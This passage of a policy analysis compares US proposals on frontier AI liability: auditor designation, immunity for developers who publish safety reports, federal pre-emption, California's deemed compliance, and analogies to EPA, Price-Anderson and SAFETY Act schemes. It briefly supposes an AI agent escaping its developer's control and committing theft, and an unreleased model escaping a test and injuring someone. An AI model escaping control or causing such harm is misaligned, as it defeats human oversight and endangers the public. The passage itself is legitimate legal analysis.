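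Industry groups wanted the state to rely on established bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, instead of inventing its own system. The Chamber of Commerce also doubted that seven commissioners could understand AI in fields as different as medicine and transport. The legislature partly met these objections by dropping the commission, telling the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and requiring working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

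TechNet remained worried that developers would face different rules in each state, pointing to a proposal for similar auditors in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. Ball had anticipated this problem by proposing auditors who could work across state lines, with each developer having to follow only its chosen auditor's standards. This would work only if many states accepted the same auditors, and California's law does not oblige other states to accept those that California designates.

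### Why a developer might still want an audit

TechNet complained in January 2026 that the bill lacked "clear incentives", and the enacted version has the same problem. In the earlier example of a developer that might cause a $2 billion harm, immunity was worth $10 million a year. If a good audit reduced the developer's chance of losing in court from 50% to 45%, it would save the developer $1 million a year. Many developers would probably spend more than that on the audit and fixing the problems it found.

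An audit can also make a developer's legal position worse. If the auditor records a weakness that the developer then fails to fix, a claimant could use the report against the developer in a lawsuit. Power companies ran the same risk when they logged dead birds under their protection plans.

The other incentives are commercial. The Judiciary Committee suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of an incentive. Ball similarly argues that, under his own scheme, a developer selling to banks or hospitals may value an official certificate more than it fears a typical fine. California's version is less useful for marketing, because the agency must publish a statement that it does not endorse any AI system. A buyer could still make an audit by a designated auditor a condition of a contract.

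A developer may also want to prepare for compulsory audits. The Assembly committee counted several Californian bills that had included an audit requirement, among them an early version of SB 53, which would have made large frontier developers hire an auditor every year. As of July 2026, none of these requirements had become law. If one does, companies will need qualified auditors, and SB 813 gives the state a way to identify them.

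### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois's frontier law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and offers them no protection from claims for damages in return. OpenAI and Anthropic still publicly supported the bill, according to the Assembly committee, which described it shortly before the governor signed it. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers that publish safety reports.

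The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs. It must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any important departures and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority to enforce them. It must also disclose its methods and conflicts of interest in the report. The state's Attorney General and emergency management agency can see the full report, and the developer publishes a summary.

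| | California's SB 813 | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Nobody | Large frontier developers, every year |
| How the state controls quality | It designates qualified auditors | It requires audits to follow generally accepted standards |
| What the public sees | Information about each auditor's methods and independence | A summary of each audit's findings |
| Effect in a lawsuit | Relevant but not conclusive | No special protection |

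The Illinois audit mainly tests whether a developer follows its own safety framework, so a developer that promised very little could pass easily. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the trade groups in California said that no such standards exist for AI. The profession has until 2028 to develop them.

The two laws could work together. An auditor might seek designation in California to reassure its clients in Illinois, and California's agency must, where practicable, let companies reuse audits they have already done to meet substantially similar requirements. A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would combine the two approaches. A federal centre would license auditors, and large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year. The auditors would also judge whether the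 developer's safety framework was adequate.

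## Bills that protect developers who publish safety reports

California's SB 813 gives a developer very little legal protection for hiring an auditor. Some other bills would give much more to a developer that publishes its own safety documents, even if no auditor has approved them. Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill, was the most generous and offered immunity for the worst disasters. The federal FRONTIER Act would exempt developers from some state laws, and California's SB 53 may let them avoid filing a duplicate report. The narrowest protection comes from an older environmental policy, which rewards companies for reporting their own violations.

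| | What the firm must do | What it gains | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model | Immunity for disasters, unless it was reckless or worse | It loses the immunity |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Publish, report and hire auditors under federal rules | Freedom from state rules on the same subjects | It faces federal fines, but the state rules stay displaced |
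| Deemed compliance under SB 53 | Follow a federal incident-reporting rule that California has designated | No separate duty to report to California | It has violated California's law |
| EPA's audit policy | Find, report and fix its own violation | No punitive penalty | EPA can seek the full penalty |

### Immunity for disasters in Illinois

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026. Section 10(a) provides that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly, if it published and followed a safety and security protocol before releasing the model, and if it published a transparency report when it released the model.

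A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm must also have either involved a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or come from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The second category would include a large theft by an AI agent that had escaped its developer's control. Ball's proposal would have left the developer liable for such a theft.

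Suppose a developer carelessly skips a test that its competitors all run, and a terrorist then uses its model to make a nerve agent that kills 300 people. In an ordinary negligence claim, the families would have to prove that a reasonable developer would have run the test and that skipping it led to the deaths. Under SB 3444 they would also have to prove recklessness, which usually means the developer knew of a serious risk and disregarded it. A developer that never looked for the danger could be negligent without being reckless. The clause covers every kind of liability, so the families could not rely on strict liability either.

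Because of the thresholds, a negligent developer could owe the full amount if its model caused $990 million of damage, but would owe nothing if it caused $1.01 billion. In court, the victims would argue that the damage was smaller, and the developer would argue that it was larger. The threshold Ball suggested did the opposite, giving developers the weakest protection against the largest claims.

The publication conditions are easy to meet. The protocol must contain a "high-level summary" of seven matters, such as how the developer tests for danger and how it protects unreleased models from theft, but the bill sets no minimum standard for any of them. For example, the developer must explain whether it uses outside assessors, but could comply by saying it doesn't. It may also redact trade secrets and other proprietary information. No agency reviews the documents, so outsiders might not check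 them closely until a victim sues.

The bill requires the developer to follow its protocol only "prior to the release" of the model. The protocol must describe how the developer will watch for harm after release, but a developer that stopped watching after a month could argue that it was still immune. The bill also waives both documents for a new model if the developer does not reasonably foresee material differences in capabilities or risks from a model it has already evaluated.

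A developer with a similar protocol could instead qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's Code of Practice, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models and publish information about those already released. Complying with another state's similar law would also be enough. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code protects a developer from private claims, but complying with either could have given it immunity in Illinois.

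Immunity on these terms would save a developer far more than it cost. The developer in the earlier example, with a 1% yearly chance of causing a $2 billion harm, had an expected liability of $10 million a year. If Illinois law applied and having to prove recklessness cut the victims' chance of winning from 50% to 5%, expected liability would fall to $1 million a year. The added cost would be close to zero, because California already makes large developers publish similar documents.

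### OpenAI's case and its critics

OpenAI supported the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer, from its global affairs team, told Illinois legislators that differing state rules could create friction without improving safety much, and that state laws work best when they lead towards a common federal system (PPC Land, 2026). A company spokesperson said the bill focused on serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

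This is a reasonable case for giving every state the same disclosure rules, but it does not explain why developers who disclose should get immunity. A better argument might be that no developer could pay for a disaster of this size, so unlimited liability would mostly frighten firms away from useful work. Insurance would address that problem more directly. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, because insurers would then have a reason to estimate the risks.

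Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", as reported in Munis's *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (2026). He exaggerated, because reckless developers would have remained liable, as would negligent ones for smaller harms. But the bill would have protected negligent developers from liability for the larger harms that worry people most.

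Two law professors also criticised the bill. Gabriel Weil of Touro University thought it would give developers near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement. Anat Lior of Drexel University pointed out that firms in highly dangerous businesses are usually liable whatever their state of mind. Her comparison may not hold, because courts have not settled whether AI development counts as highly dangerous. Even so, SB 3444 would have demanded less care than the negligence law that applies to ordinary businesses.

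The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question, as the group described it, did not mention the bill's conditions. Including them might have slightly reduced the opposition.

Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, another Illinois bill. It would have required developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection, and set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It would also have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Munis mentions no legal protection in return for publishing the plan.

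Cunningham himself wrote in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief from liability. The bill never reached a final version. The Senate extended its committee deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. OpenAI also supported SB 315, which the state enacted that summer without any liability protection, so the company evidently accepted disclosure rules without requiring immunity in return.

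### Senator Lummis's RISE Act

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a federal bill that also offered developers immunity in exchange for disclosure. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would have protected developers from civil claims over errors by AI products that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals used to serve their clients. Like SB 3444, it excluded recklessness and deliberate misconduct. Congress has not passed it.

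A developer would have had to publish a description of the model and the instructions that govern its behaviour. It could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and had to justify each redaction in writing. It also had to tell professionals about the product's known failures and the tasks it suited, and update this information within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new failure.

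These conditions suit the protection better than those in SB 3444 do. A doctor who reads that a diagnostic tool performs badly on scans of children can avoid using it on them. If she ignores the warning, her patient can sue her, and she probably has insurance. By contrast, a member of the public can do very little with a high-level summary of how a developer tests whether its model helps people make nerve agents.

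But the RISE Act could have left victims with nobody to sue. Suppose a developer carelessly fails to discover that its tool misreads children's scans, and a doctor reasonably relies on the tool. The patient would recover nothing, because the doctor was not negligent and the developer was not reckless. Unlike negligence law, disclosure doesn't cover failures that a developer should have found but didn't.

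### Pre-emption in the FRONTIER Act

Pre-emption in its crudest form protects developers from state law unconditionally, however they behave. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already displaces state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the Commission has the power to pre-empt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

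Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, instead offered developers a bargain in their June draft of the Great American AI Act, which included a three-year pre-emption of state laws on how developers build AI models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that this would have covered a Californian law on disclosing training data. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft contained the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but that its pre-emption was so broad that the draft was harmful overall.

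The two sponsors narrowed the pre-emption when they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July. Section 9(b) of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure about catastrophic risks
- outside audits of how developers manage those risks
- reports of safety incidents.

States could still regulate the businesses that use AI, protect children, set rules for their own use of AI and enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. California's law on training data would probably survive, because it is not about catastrophic risk. But the new pre-emption has no time limit, whereas the June version would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it.

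In return, developers would have federal duties that depend on their size. Every frontier developer would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. A "very large" one, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would have to retain an independent verification organisation. That organisation would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweighed it.

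These duties are heavier than the state ones they would replace. Fines could reach $1 million for each day a violation continues, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal rules. The bill would also let the federal government suspend a dangerous model.

### Gaps in the pre-emption clause

Section 9 protects more companies than the bill regulates. It covers anyone who builds or owns an AI model, while the federal duties begin at 10^26 operations. A state could not require the developer of a model just below that threshold to publish its assessment of catastrophic risk, and federal law would not require it either.

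The bill would also ban state rules as soon as it became law, but large developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and arrange audits. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, quotes the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) as praising the bill but wanting state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready.

The meaning of "new" is also unclear. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new because they were in force before Congress acted. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office states that the clause is aimed at SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but a court might give more weight to the statute's wording than to a sponsor's summary.

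Victims would keep most of their claims. The Supreme Court has sometimes treated duties under negligence law as "requirements" that a federal statute can displace, but the FRONTIER Act preserves generally applicable law, and negligence is among the most general kinds of law. A state could probably also make AI developers strictly liable for harm, since strict liability is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. The clause therefore protects developers from state regulators but leaves them exposed to lawsuits. SB 3444 would have done almost the reverse, and would have stopped applying if Congress enacted overlapping rules such as those in the FRONTIER Act.

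The bill does give immunity to the auditors. Victims of a catastrophe could not sue an independent verification organisation that held a federal licence when it assessed the model, even if the organisation had been careless. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An auditor that followed the bill's rules could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

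The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a statute that protects suppliers of vaccines and other emergency medicines. Without some protection, perhaps nobody would agree to audit a model that could cause billions of dollars of damage. But the immunity removes one of an auditor's main reasons to be thorough, leaving it with its licence and reputation to protect. A cap on the auditor's liability would have kept some of the incentive that immunity removes.

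### One rulebook, or a federal minimum

Industry's main argument for pre-emption is that companies cannot easily follow fifty sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that pre-empting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast. CCIA expects about $561 billion of this to come from extra tax revenue if businesses adopt AI faster.

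That estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers AI laws of every kind, most of which Section 9(b) would not affect. The three states' frontier laws are also so similar that a developer can use the same documents to meet much of what all three require.

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, worried about the cost to smaller firms. He also gave a better example of conflicting laws from online safety, where some laws require age checks and others restrict the personal information needed to perform them (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Similar conflicts could develop between frontier AI laws as more states pass them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill on safety protocols and incident reports in the next session.

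In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that a federal law should pre-empt state rules only if it meets minimum conditions, including government standards, tests before release and independent checks. Even then, ARI says, Congress should displace only state rules on the exact functions it has taken over, and compliance with the federal rules should not create immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability under state law.

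It argues against trusting rules that developers write because, by its account, all three leading developers have retreated from or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years. On that evidence, it would be unwise to presume that a developer took reasonable care because it followed its own plan. The case against a presumption is weaker if the government sets a demanding standard and a competent auditor confirms that the developer meets it. A court should then give compliance considerable weight, but the common law already allows this without a presumption.

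On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which state laws that protected the public more than the federal one would survive and weaker ones would be overridden. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

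Under the Clean Water Act, federal standards are already a floor, and states may set stricter ones. But a floor gives developers much less protection from differing rules. A firm would have to follow the federal law and any stricter state law. It would be spared only the weaker state rules, which were probably the least troublesome.

Courts or regulators would also have to decide which law was more protective. Suppose the federal law required developers to report any loss of control over a model within 30 days. SB 53 sets a shorter deadline of 15 days, but it covers a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. If a court compared the laws clause by clause, it might apply the federal rule to a loss of control that harmed no one and California's deadline to a fatal one.

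Members of both parties support the floor. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January 2027, would reject a bill that stopped states from going further, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In Semafor's *Debatable*, Lummis also argued for a national minimum that states could exceed. Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress, so the original section 9(b) has poor prospects. Keith reports that none of the three speakers at a December panel on pre-emption was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

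### Deemed compliance under SB 53

California has a less drastic way to avoid duplicate reports. The deemed-compliance clause in section 22757.13 of SB 53 lets a developer follow a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting instead of the state's own rules. The protection covers only incident reports, not a large developer's safety framework.

A federal rule qualifies if its reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter, and its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It need not require developers to send anything to California, so the state might learn nothing about an incident directly from the developer. Members of the public can also file reports (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

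The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced in July 2026, shows why equivalence could be hard to establish. It would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, which is also California's usual deadline. But it would exclude incidents during structured testing and cover only systems that a company offers to others. If an unreleased model escaped from a test and injured someone, the developer would have to tell California but perhaps not Homeland Security, so the two rules are probably not equivalent.

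A developer that intends to use a designated federal rule must declare this to the Office of Emergency Services. The state then treats the developer as complying with California's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal rule. This lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designation, which the office must do if the federal rule no longer meets the two tests.

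If the developer breaks the federal rule after making this declaration, it violates SB 53. This could make a voluntary federal document binding. Suppose federal guidance recommends that developers report within three days. A developer that had chosen to follow the guidance but reported on the tenth day would violate California's law, even though it would have met the state's ordinary deadline. California's attorney general could then seek up to $1 million from a large developer, even if the federal agency did nothing.

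A developer would therefore use this option mainly to avoid writing two reports, and it would lose the protection where it failed to comply. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a developer that ignored its federal duties would still be exempt from the state ones.

### Rewards for confessing: the EPA's audit policy

A company that discovers its own violation may prefer to stay silent, because a report gives the regulator evidence against it. EPA has tried to encourage reporting since 1995 through its audit policy, which it revised in 2000. If a company reports a violation and meets nine conditions, EPA waives the part of the civil penalty that reflects how serious the violation was, and generally will not recommend criminal charges against the company. EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the law.

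The company must have found the violation through an audit or a systematic compliance programme, not through monitoring that the law already required. It must tell EPA within 21 days, and before the government or anyone else would probably have found the violation. It normally has 60 days to correct the violation, and must prevent a recurrence and cooperate with EPA. Repeat violations and those that caused serious actual harm do not qualify. A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery gets 75% off the punitive part of the penalty.

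Suppose a company saved $200,000 by not installing a filter and would face a further $500,000 as punishment. If it confesses and meets all the conditions, it pays $200,000. If it keeps quiet and EPA finds out, it pays $700,000. The company can expect to save money by confessing only if it thinks its chance of being caught is above 2/7, or about 29%.

The evidence fits this reasoning. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. Leniency seems to work best when facilities also face a credible threat of enforcement.

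Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those EPA found through its ordinary enforcement. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), they concluded that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor and more often concerned paperwork than pollution. This is partly because the policy excludes the most harmful violations.

Toffel and Short later found, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), that facilities which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves then improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators inspected them less. Firms that disclose violations may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure, but disclosures of minor violations may still be useful if they identify companies that take compliance seriously.

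Some state AI laws have borrowed from this approach. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have given a company an affirmative defence if it found a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, then corrected it and followed a recognised risk-management framework. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect. A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 has a similar defence. It depends on how the company found the violation and does not expressly require the company to report the violation to the state, which is the main thing EPA gets in return for its leniency.

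EPA's conditions would suit voluntary AI audits better than compulsory ones. California's audits are voluntary, so the state could waive fines for SB 53 violations that they uncover. Illinois's annual audits are compulsory from 2028, and EPA's policy would not reward a company for finding violations through audits the law requires. Illinois could relax that condition, but it would then be forgiving violations that auditors would have reported anyway.

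Suffering an incident is not in itself a violation, so a developer that reports one is more likely to fear that victims will use the report in court. Congress addressed this fear in a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. A company's report to the federal government under that law, and documents created solely to prepare it, cannot be used as evidence or obtained by the other side in a lawsuit. Victims can still get the company's ordinary records, such as server logs and internal emails.

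AI bills have so far offered less protection. The FRONTIER Act exempts auditors' reports from public-records requests, but this would not stop a victim from demanding a copy from the developer during a lawsuit. The AI Incident Reporting Act would let developers file a first report in good faith and correct it later, according to Nathaniel Moran's office, and would protect sensitive information. A rule like the one for cyberattacks would give developers another reason to be frank, and victims would lose only a document that would not otherwise have existed.

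## Capped liability for nuclear operators and anti-terrorism technology

Two American statutes cap a company's liability for a disaster. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers operators of nuclear reactors, and the SAFETY Act of 2002 covers sellers of anti-terrorism technology. To qualify, a company must get a federal agency's approval and buy liability insurance. Congress passed both laws because it feared that companies would stay out of a useful business if one accident or attack could ruin them.

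### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build and run a reactor, and the licence brings it into the liability scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that reactor owners must assume all liability for nuclear damages that courts award to the public, so a victim doesn't have to work out whether the operator or one of its suppliers was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also waive most of its legal defences, which makes it close to strictly liable. In return, the Act caps the total that the owner and the rest of the industry must pay, even if the owner was careless.

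The first layer of money is compulsory insurance. Each site must have the most liability cover the market offers, currently $500 million. A single pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, sells all of it. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site. The $500 million is a lifetime limit, as American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* page states, so a payment for one accident leaves less for the next. Ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

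The second layer is the retrospective premium, which owners pay only after an accident. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this layer can provide up to about $15 billion. If a court finds that claims may exceed that, each owner can owe up to 5% more, which brings the cap to about $16.3 billion.

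If damages exceed the cap, Congress decides whether to provide more money. The Act sets out a procedure for that decision but does not specify where the money would come from. Congress has extended the scheme five times, most recently in 2024, and it now runs until the end of 2065.

### Who would pay for a $20 billion accident

Suppose an accident at one reactor did $20 billion of damage to the public.

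| Layer | Who pays | Amount | Still unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | American Nuclear Insurers | $0.5 billion | $19.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 reactors, $158.0 million for each | $15.0 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 5% surcharge | The same owners, $7.9 million for each reactor | $0.75 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Above the cap | Taxpayers or others, if Congress so decides; otherwise the victims | $3.7 billion | |

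The company that ran the damaged reactor would owe $165.9 million for it, which is less than 1% of the public's losses and the same amount per reactor as every other owner. A company with ten reactors and no part in the accident would owe $1.66 billion. The first company would also lose its reactor. The NRC requires owners to carry a separate $1.06 billion of insurance to stabilise and decontaminate their own sites, a rule it added after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

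Victims might wait a long time for their money. The Act limits retrospective premiums to $24.7 million per reactor per year, or about $2.3 billion across the industry, so that one accident does not bankrupt the other owners. At that rate, the owners could take nearly seven years to pay in full. A federal court would also have to approve a plan for ranking the claims once payments passed 15% of the available funds.

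A worse accident is quite possible. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 did more than $90 billion of damage to the Japanese public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that after a similar disaster, American owners would pay three sets of retrospective premiums, one for each reactor that released radiation, which would raise the cap to $47.8 billion. That would cover little more than half of the damage.

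### Claims after Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to the largest payments under the Act so far. Insurers had $140 million available for the site. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom later returned the unspent money. They also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages and later settled a class action over economic losses. They paid about $71 million in total, including litigation costs, and the last case ended in 2003.

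No American accident has yet caused enough damage to reach the second layer, so the retrospective premiums are untested. Three Mile Island is good evidence that the insurers can pay modest claims quickly, but owners would have to find the money for the premiums after a much worse accident, when regulators might have shut some of the owners' reactors for inspection.

### The subsidy argument

Critics of the Act argue that the cap is a subsidy. If an accident could do $90 billion of damage and the industry would pay only $16.3 billion, reactor owners do not bear the full cost of the risk they create. The cap lowers their insurance costs, which makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is when compared with other sources of electricity. It also gives them less reason to spend money on preventing the worst accidents.

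The size of the subsidy depends mainly on how likely such an accident is. Suppose a single reactor could cause $90 billion of damage, leaving $73.7 billion above the cap. If the chance of this were one in a million each year, the cap would be worth about $74,000 a year to the reactor's owner; if it were one in 10,000, the cap would be worth about $7.4 million a year, several times the average insurance premium. Accidents of this size are too rare for us to tell from experience which figure is closer. Neither figure includes what an owner saves below the cap because other owners share the bill.

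Defenders of the cap reply that even unlimited liability would be limited in practice by what a company can pay. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body for nuclear engineers and scientists, points out that winning a lawsuit doesn't help a victim if the utility has run out of money. Under Price-Anderson, victims can at least count on a large fund. This is a good reason for compulsory insurance and pooling, but a weaker one for the cap itself, because Congress could require the same insurance and premiums and still let victims pursue the responsible company for the rest of its assets.

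A second reply is that pooled premiums make operators watch one another, because an owner in Georgia could have to pay for bad management in Ohio. The industry polices itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), INPO once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by sharing its unheeded warnings with the company's board and the NRC. Owners that want cover from the industry's mutual insurer must belong to INPO.

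The pooled premium probably explains only part of this. If the yearly chance of a very large accident somewhere in the country were one in a thousand, an owner's expected bill would be about $166,000 per reactor per year, which would hardly pay for a few inspectors. Owners have more to fear from losing public support for nuclear power or from tougher regulation after someone else's accident. Trout lists peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of regulatory action among the reasons self-regulation worked. These pressures could make operators watch one another even without a cap on liability.

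### Designation and certification under the SAFETY Act

The Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies (SAFETY) Act similarly limits liability for products meant to stop terrorist attacks. If a bomb gets past a scanner, the victims may sue the scanner's maker as well as the bomber. Congress worried that this risk would keep useful equipment off the market.

A seller applies to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) with a description of its technology and evidence that it works. The Government Technology & Services Coalition's *SAFETY Act Fact Sheet* (2012) lists criteria that include proven effectiveness or earlier use by the government, readiness for immediate deployment, and potential liability that is extraordinarily large or impossible to quantify. DHS also considers whether the seller would probably withhold the technology from the market without protection. The law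 firm Venable (2018) reports that unsupported claims have never been enough, and that applicants have to supply data, tighten their hiring and set up quality controls.

Approval comes at two levels. The lower one, designation, limits the seller's liability for an act of terrorism to the amount of insurance that DHS requires it to carry. Claimants must sue in federal court and cannot get punitive damages, or damages for distress unless they were physically harmed. The court also subtracts from their award any money they receive from other sources, such as their own insurance (Petrone Risk's *SAFETY Act*, a consultancy's guide).

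Certification, the higher level, requires designation first. A government contracting clause reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Safety Act Block Designation/Certification* (2009) defines certification as a finding that the technology will perform as intended, meets the seller's specifications and is safe to use. The seller can then use the government contractor defence, which defeats claims that the design was defective. Courts developed this defence for companies that build equipment, such as military helicopters, to the government's own specifications. Under the SAFETY Act, courts presume that the defence applies even if the seller's customer is private. To overcome the presumption, victims must show that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct in what it told DHS.

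Suppose a scanner's maker carries the required $50 million of insurance, and an attack that its scanner should have prevented does $400 million of damage. The maker and its insurer would pay at most $50 million if the scanner were designated under the SAFETY Act, and probably nothing if it were certified. The Act has no industry pool to cover the rest and no procedure for asking Congress to do so. It therefore protects sellers at least as well as Price-Anderson protects reactor owners, but gives victims much less. A business that used the scanner would remain liable for its own negligence, according to a summary of the Act in PSPA's *Safety Act Designation*.

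The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has approved more than 1,000 technologies, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS OKs 1,000th Anti-Terrorism Product Under SAFETY Act*. DHS uses the word "technology" broadly, and its *Approved Technologies* list includes software, a mail-screening service, and the security programmes of One World Trade Center and the Philadelphia Eagles' stadium, with their guards, procedures and training. Most of the approvals listed from May and June 2025 last about five years, so fewer approvals are in force at any time than DHS has granted in total.

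### An attempt to use the SAFETY Act in court

Nobody tested the Act's protection in court for its first 15 years. In October 2017, a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel killed 58 people at a music festival, and more than 4,400 claimants sued the hotel's owner, MGM Resorts. The contractor that guarded the festival had approval under the Act, but MGM did not. In 2018 MGM sued survivors in federal court, arguing that the contractor's approval also protected the company that had hired it (Los Angeles Times, *MGM sues Las Vegas massacre survivors*, 2018).

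Brian Finch, a Washington lawyer quoted in the ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law*, called this the first test of the Act and thought MGM was wrong. DHS had certified the contractor, but it had not designated the shooting as an act of terrorism. By Venable's count, MGM's filings put the question of whether it was such an act before eight different judges. MGM then settled virtually all of the claims, according to its lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson (*MGM Resorts Negotiates Settlement of Mass Shooting Litigation*), so the litigation did not resolve how far the Act reaches. Sellers have paid for applications and insurance to get a protection that might turn out to be broader or narrower than they expect.

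### What AI proposals have borrowed

Trout would apply most of Price-Anderson to frontier developers. They would have to carry insurance and would face strict liability, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or could easily have done so. Only the developer would be liable to outsiders, even if another business had deployed the model. He argues that the companies most likely to succeed in AI are those that most underestimate its dangers, and that insurance premiums would make them pay for the risk now. The cap could be high, but he doubts that raising it far above $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

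A later paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), adds that the details of the insurance mandate would matter a great deal. If many insurers competed, they might underprice the risk and demand few precautions. Trout would prefer one specialised insurer that covered only catastrophes, ideally a mutual owned by the developers. In a blog post for LawAI, he compares this with fire insurance. A company that insures a whole street benefits when fireproofing one house protects the others, whereas the homeowner gets no reward for protecting the neighbours. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in the conclusion, though his employer did not fund the research.

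His mandate would also forbid developers from insuring themselves entirely through subsidiaries, known as captives. A captive keeps the loss within the same corporate group, so no outsider with money at stake examines the developer's safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored captives, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

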